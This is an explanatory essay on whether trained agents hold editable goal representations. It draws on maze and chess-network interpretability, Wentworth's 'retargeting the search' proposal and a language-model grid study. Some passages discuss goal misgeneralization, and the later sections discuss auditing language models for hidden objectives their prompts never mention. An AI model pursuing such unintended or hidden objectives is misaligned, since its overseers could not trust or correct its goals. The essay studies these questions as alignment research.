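When keys are scarce, an agent that values them for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls such levels approximately non-distinguishing, and gives the example of 3 keys and 10 chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, most levels distinguish the two goals, because an agent that values keys will make long detours for them. Adding these levels to training would reduce the reward an agent gets if it values keys. This would help it learn the right objective, but wouldn't encourage it to store that objective separately, because the reward rule would still be the same in every level.

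### What the world-model theorem covers

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain a recoverable model of its environment. In Daw's terms, this model is T, the probabilities that govern where each action leads. The proof might seem to give a firmer reason to expect separate parts.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent must observe the full state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then the lift", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal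 of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

Richens and colleagues recover the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose they want to know the probability P that moving right from a certain square succeeds. They give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- take action a first, then move right from that square 100 times and succeed at most k times
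- take action b first, then do the same and succeed more than k times.

A competent agent's first action indicates which outcome is more likely. If P is 0.7, the agent should choose b when k is 60 and a when k is 80. The experimenters vary k, find that the agent's choice switches near 70, and estimate P at about 0.7.

If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

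With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101. At depth 2 the limit is 0.75, which is too large to be useful. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without encoding these probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions and can't see the whole state, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. These agents still take a goal as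 an input.

Neither result applies to the mouse, because it has one built-in task and can't be offered bets. A narrow agent may also not need the model. Suppose each move on the open grid with a fixed target fails 40% of the time, whatever its direction. "Right, then up" is still an optimal policy, as it was when every move succeeded, so nobody could recover the failure rate from the policy.

Writing a location into channel 55 gives the mouse a goal of depth one, such as "eventually reach this square", and the theorem guarantees nothing at depth one. For these edits to substitute for the missing input, the mouse would have to pursue a sequence of edited targets, or choose between two of them according to how likely each was to succeed.

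More fundamentally, the theorem takes the goal as given. It assumes an agent with a separate goal input and shows that the agent has a model of the world, but it doesn't show that an agent with a model has a separate goal. Richens and colleagues add that the model is encoded in the policy and that they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. An accurate model would be useful to an agent with a new objective, but an agent could have such a model and still have no place to specify that objective.

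### The case against goal slots

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that training will not normally produce a goal slot attached to a general goal-achieving engine. It describes the alternative as a collection of heuristics that activate in particular contexts. On this view, it may be useful to say that the system has a goal, but the goal summarizes its behaviour rather than causing it.

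The main argument, which the essay quotes from Beren Millidge, is that an agent ready for any goal would have to learn and retain information that is useless for its current one. It would also have to give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. On the open grid with a fixed target, "right, then up" is such a shortcut, and an agent able to go anywhere can't rely on it. The essay adds that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules trained separately.

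This argument is persuasive about full separation, where a system would accept any goal, but much less so about the position of the cheese. The mouse needed that position in almost every training maze, so keeping it available helped with the task it was trained on. This argument and the compression argument therefore agree more than they first appear to. Both predict a specialised network that stores what varies within its task and builds the rest into its weights.

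The essay also argues that even if a system had an internal objective, that objective might not control its behaviour. Its example is a hospital planner that gets several operation plans from a language model, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The planner wouldn't necessarily find creative ways to reduce lawsuits, because its behaviour depends on which plans the language model proposes as well as on how the classifier rates them. For the same reason, replacing the classifier to give the planner a new objective might not work well, since the planner would still choose from the same few plans and none of them might suit the new objective.

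### Which observations favour which side

The best evidence for separability is that editing one activation can send the mouse along a route to a place where training never put cheese. Heuristics tied to particular mazes would be unlikely to produce such a coherent response. Further evidence is that Sokoban agents can handle more boxes and targets than they trained on, which suggests that they apply one procedure to whatever targets they detect.

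Other observations fit the heuristics better. In the mouse network's last convolutional layer, the same channels steer the mouse towards the cheese and towards the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that channel 121 favours moving up and channel 73 favours moving right. When channel 73's activation was high and the cheese was outside the region where it was placed in training, the mouse went right in 98% of the sampled mazes, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33%.

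Setting sixteen important channels in that layer to zero changed many of the mouse's preferences, but in the maze tested it would still have gone to the cheese. The rest of the layer evidently carried enough information to get it there. According to the post, this is a poor test because some of these channels are never near zero in normal use. Still, the result suggests that the later computation is spread widely, as does the mismatch between policy and critic in CoinRun.

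These observations come from different parts of the computation, so they needn't conflict. Finding one signal that changed the objective everywhere, in an agent trained on only a single reward, would be stronger evidence against the heuristics view. The compression argument would be in doubt if several new networks trained with widely varying targets had no editable signal for the target's position. A direct test would be to repeat the sister-network comparison with several networks for each region and make the same edits in all of them.

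## Do the results carry over to larger systems?

The clearest evidence for editable goal signals comes from small networks in simple worlds. A language model can have thousands of times as many weights as the mouse's network. Apart from their size, the small agents had four features that made them easy to study:

1. Each place had its own cell in a channel, so an experimenter who wanted to mark a place knew where to write.
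2. The targets were visible, so an experimenter could move one and look for activations that moved with it.
3. There were only a few kinds of target.
4. Success was easy to score, because the agent either reached the target or didn't.

Larger systems have only some of these features. A chess network may have separate activations for each square, but its goal is to win, which doesn't correspond to any one square. A robot may lose sight of the object it is reaching for. A language model can be given more goals than anyone could test, and people may disagree about whether it has achieved a goal such as "give helpful advice". Such systems could still contain an editable goal, but marking a cell on a map would not be an obvious way to change it.

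### Retargeting a learned search

A proposal that predates the maze experiments would use edits of this kind to make AI systems safe. Researchers often divide that problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that is safe to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argues that with good enough tools for looking inside a network, people could solve the inner part by writing the goal in directly. He calls this retargeting the search, and it has three steps:

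1. Find the system's internal concept of what it should pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve the chosen concept.

Extending the results to larger systems assumes that those systems have a usable concept of the intended goal and that training has given them a general-purpose search that can accept different goals.

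The small agents meet these requirements only in part. Writing a target into the mouse's channels resembles the last step, and the Sokoban network has a search-like process that works for whatever targets are on the board. But the mouse's new target was a position, which the experimenters could specify by choosing a cell, and a user's intentions can't be specified that way. Nobody has shown that the Sokoban process can work for any goal other than getting boxes onto targets. The results from these small agents therefore offer some support for changing a target location, but Wentworth's proposal requires replacing the objective itself.

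Wentworth concedes that specifying the goal may be more like writing in the system's own internal language than picking a concept from a list, and that some goals may be hard to express in that language. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He thinks developers would probably have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was still forming, to avoid ending up with a misaligned system before they retargeted it. He also wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

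Either assumption could also be false. Wentworth replies that many rival proposals would then probably fail too, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second reply is a conjecture, since nobody has established that dangerous capabilities require such a search.

### Search or heuristics?

Much of the discussion of Wentworth's post concerns whether large systems will contain such a search. One commenter doubted it because training favours efficient computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its behaviour would depend mostly on how it generates them. Changing the rule for choosing among them may therefore have little effect on what it does.

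Wentworth replied that a search doesn't have to try everything. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, ranks each partial route by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting to square n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from there to the target. It extends the most promising route first, so it may never examine most of the maze. The commenter answered that the estimate h, called the heuristic, is specific to the goal, so an experimenter would have to replace it as well.

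Some heuristics work for any target, while others work for only one. Wentworth's example is straight-line distance, which is the length of the route if there were no walls. From (2, 3) to a target at (8, 11), it is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If the target moves to (5, 7), the same formula gives 5. An agent might instead have memorised the number of steps from every square to (8, 11). This table is a better guide to that target because it takes the walls into account, but it is useless for any other. An agent that always had the same target in training could rely on the table, while varied targets would favour the formula.

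Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that retargeting would be inefficient. Stockfish's search through possible moves could serve any aim, but its strength also depends on specialised rules for judging which positions are likely to win. Someone could easily change its aim to having as many pawns as possible, but would lose the benefit of those rules and would probably have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. The commenter expected a retargeted system to lose out to systems trained for their own goals. Another participant thought that developers could retarget all the relevant systems, so inefficiency would matter less.

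It is also unclear which search an experimenter should retarget. People can plan for almost any task. Wentworth gives the example of someone whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But some part of the person decides what to plan for next. The first commenter asked what would happen if that part were replaced with a fixed goal and, if the system would still work well, why training hadn't already put a fixed concept of reward there.

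Wentworth answered that only the outermost search needs a new goal. A system may call the same search repeatedly on smaller problems, and it should keep choosing those problems itself. The commenter accepted that retargeting might work on a system built like this, but still expected search to play only a minor role in real systems.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some evidence on this dispute comes from a larger network, the one in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone to test whether it had learned to look ahead. The network has 109 million weights, about thirty times as many as the mouse's. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it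 keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between the squares.

The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. Each has a single winning first move. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight (move 1), Black captures it (move 2) and White gives checkmate with a rook (move 3). For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for example by removing a piece. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. In other experiments, they set chosen attention weights to zero.

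They measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. The last column below shows how each fall would change the probability of a move that started at 50%.

| What the researchers changed | Fall in log odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Activations where move 3 lands, layer 10 | 1.88 on average | 13% |
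| Activations on the most influential unrelated square, layer 10 | 0.55 on average | 37% |
| One attention weight linking the squares of moves 3 and 1 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | 18% or less |
| Attention weights that carry the consequences of move 3 | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | 18% or less |

A probe could also identify move 3's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move to choose its current one.

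The edits made the winning move less likely, but none of them changed the network's aim of winning. To lose on purpose against a weak opponent, the network would have to look ahead to positions in which the opponent could hardly avoid winning. The experiments decoded and disrupted part of a plan, but they don't show a swap of location, type or objective.

The network's training also limits the comparison with the mouse. The network learned to imitate the results of explicit searches that used an earlier network. Those searches were designed to win, so the network acquired that aim by imitation instead of from rewards in its own play.

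Later work found that the look-ahead goes further and covers more than one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, decoded some information about moves up to the seventh ahead, although accuracy at that distance was low. Cruz also found that, in 609 puzzles with alternative sequences of moves, corrupting the squares that mattered for one sequence often led the network to choose the other. As with the rerouted Sokoban agents, this changes the plan but not the goal.

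Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how a newer Leela network selects candidate moves. They approximated its layers with sparse features, similar to those of the autoencoders trained on the Heist network, and switched features off to see which moves became less likely. In one position, the network gave a 28.8% probability to an immediate checkmate with the queen and 35.8% to a pawn capture. The researchers traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence.

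They also found that the computations behind different candidate moves are highly parallel and spread across the network. This is evidence, though not decisive, against a single search process with one place to enter a goal. The network's final stage scores each move using only the activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands, so the design encourages separate computations. Those computations could still use the same standard for what makes a move good.

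### When later layers override the look-ahead

Even if an experimenter gave Leela's look-ahead a new aim, the network might not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, the look-ahead appeared to work normally, though the effects of the edits were somewhat smaller.

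In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they calculated the expected change in a concept c, such as the threats the opponent poses:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(s′) − c(s)].

The sum is over all legal moves, π(m) is the probability of move m, and s and s′ are the positions before and after the move. The researchers found the direction in the network's activations that most increases Δc, then added or subtracted a vector in that direction.

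The best edit, which made the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original network had missed, but it failed 129 that the original had solved. The overall solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

Among the chess experiments, this comes closest to changing what the network pursues. But the researchers counted only winning solutions as successes, and the edit changed how much risk the network would take to reach them. That is more like a preference between ways of winning than a new objective. A new objective might make the network skilfully protect its king against strong opponents, even if that meant losing the game.

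The forgotten puzzles are also a problem for Wentworth's proposal, which assumes that the search controls the system's behaviour. A separate output of the network estimates its chances of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So neither the look-ahead nor the estimate determined the network's move, much as the policy and critic responded to different things in CoinRun. Retargeting only the look-ahead or only the estimate might leave the network's preference for safe moves in place.

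### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a task much like the mouse's. The model receives a grid of symbols, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls, and is prompted to reach G in as few steps as possible. It reasons in text, names one move, and then receives the updated grid. The researchers made each cell a single token, the unit of text a language model processes, so the grid kept some of the cell-by-cell layout of the mouse's channels.

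They first tried to reconstruct the grid from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. A non-linear probe identified the contents of cells with about 70% accuracy. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded map was blurred and marked several cells near the goal as the goal, but the probe's best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two steps off. A non-linear probe can compute some of the map itself, so this is weaker evidence of a ready-made map than the cheese-tracking channels, which Mini and colleagues could recognise by eye.

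The researchers also decoded part of the model's plan. After the model reasoned, their best decoder predicted its next move with 66.5% accuracy. Before it reasoned, a decoder of the same size predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), so the activations contained some information about later moves, but far less than the Sokoban networks' activations did.

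If the decoded map reflects the model's internal representation of the grid, it might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be true, but some random mistakes would also be right for a slightly different map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probe must have missed information that the model used.

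The researchers ran a preliminary resampling experiment on 7 × 7 grids to test whether they could control the model as well as read it. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at any one of three layers changed the model's move in 0 of 456 runs, even when they targeted the altered cells. Copying at every layer did change the move, but only at the tokens for the grid or just before the model gave its move.

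The all-layer edit's success is unsurprising because the model gets its information about the grid mostly through the activations at the grid's tokens. Replacing these at every layer is much like typing a different grid into the prompt. Replacing everything just before the answer comes close to copying the answer. When the goal's position differed, the edit at the grid's tokens swapped the location, but much as changing the mouse's picture would. The rest of the study shows only decoding.

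The failure of single-layer edits is more informative. An edit to one layer of the mouse's network can affect all later computation. In a language model, earlier layers may already have copied the goal's position to other tokens, and editing the grid's tokens doesn't remove those copies. Arghal and colleagues tested only three layers, one at a time, so editing a few well-chosen layers together might still work.

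When the grid contained a useless key, the model also picked it up in 17% of runs without being asked to, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent trained on Keys and Chests also collected useless keys, but it learned to do so from its reward, whereas the language model probably learned to from text. Changing the position of G might not remove the language model's habit.

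### Steering robots

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and an instruction in words into a short sequence of movements. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of when adding a vector to such a model's activations will predictably change what the robot does.

They hold the instruction fixed and choose a physical quantity ψ, such as the height of an object. They define steering as working if adding more of the steering vector never lowers the expected value of ψ after the robot's movements. The right vector can depend on the situation, since raising the gripper lifts a cup only if the gripper is holding it.

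Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the physical system, there is a representation from which a linear probe can predict ψ for any planned movement to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a representation. They also tested linear probing and steering on OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model, and report that both remained competitive with much more flexible non-linear methods.

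Lifting an object higher while following the same instruction changes how the robot does its task, but isn't a type or objective swap. If ψ were the position of the robot's hand, a strong enough edit could perhaps produce a location swap. The definition of ψ also allows it to be a score for some other objective. But the experimenter would then have to supply that objective and find a vector that promotes it in each situation, so a successful edit wouldn't show that the robot model already had a part that represents objectives.

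### Goals that arrive in the prompt

Language models and robot models are a poor direct test of whether training on one reward produces a redirectable goal. A language model first learns to predict text by people with many different aims, then performs tasks given in prompts. A robot model learns from demonstrations and follows instructions. Because both have trained on varied goals, they resemble a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), more than the mouse's policy, π(a|s). An edit that redirects one of them may only have the same effect as changing its instruction.

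A better test would use a language model that has learned to pursue an objective its prompts never mention. Arghal and colleagues cite Marks, Treutlein and others, who audit language models for hidden objectives, and Li, Phuong and Tan, who teach models to report them. Besides finding the hidden objective, the experimenter would have to replace it and check that the model now used its skills to pursue the new one.

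Even then, the signal might come from pretraining. To find out, the experimenter could make the same edit in a copy of the model saved before it learned the hidden objective. If the edit redirected that copy too, the later training hadn't created the mechanism. The experimenter could also compare the edit with an ordinary instruction to pursue the new objective. If both changed the same activations in the same way, the edit would probably be working through the model's ability to follow instructions.

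### How far to extrapolate

The chess results give the best reason to expect some of the findings from small networks to carry over. Leela is much larger than the mouse's network and performs a far harder task, yet it also stores information about particular future moves on particular squares. Changing one of its roughly 1.5 million attention weights can noticeably alter its choice. The argument that varied targets favour a separate signal doesn't depend on network size. The goal's position was also decodable in GPT-OSS-20B.

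However, these studies mostly show that information about places and plans carries over. None shows a change of objective, though few of the experiments were designed to produce one. Controlling these systems also seems harder than decoding information from them. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Choi, Huang and others, who found that probes can often read information about a prompt from a single layer, while edits have to be more widespread to have a measurable effect. Design and training may explain this gap as much as size does, since nobody has compared small and large versions of the same agent.

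Harder tasks also make it difficult to tell a failed edit from a lack of skill. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of their task that hid most of the grid until the agent came close. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when they tested it, both backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends. They left this version out of their main study. Newer models may do better, but if an agent rarely reaches its ordinary target, an experimenter can't judge whether an edit has redirected it.

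It seems reasonable to expect a small result to hold in a larger system if four conditions are met:

- Training varied the thing that the experimenter wants to change.
- The edit reaches all the important copies of the old signal.
- Later parts of the system don't override the result.
- The system is competent enough, and success clear enough, for the experimenter to recognise a new goal.

Larger systems may well meet these conditions for the location of a target or the details of a plan. An objective that stayed the same throughout training fails the first condition regardless of network size. A language model might represent many other objectives because its pretraining text describes them, but the ability to redirect it would come from that text rather than from training on one reward.
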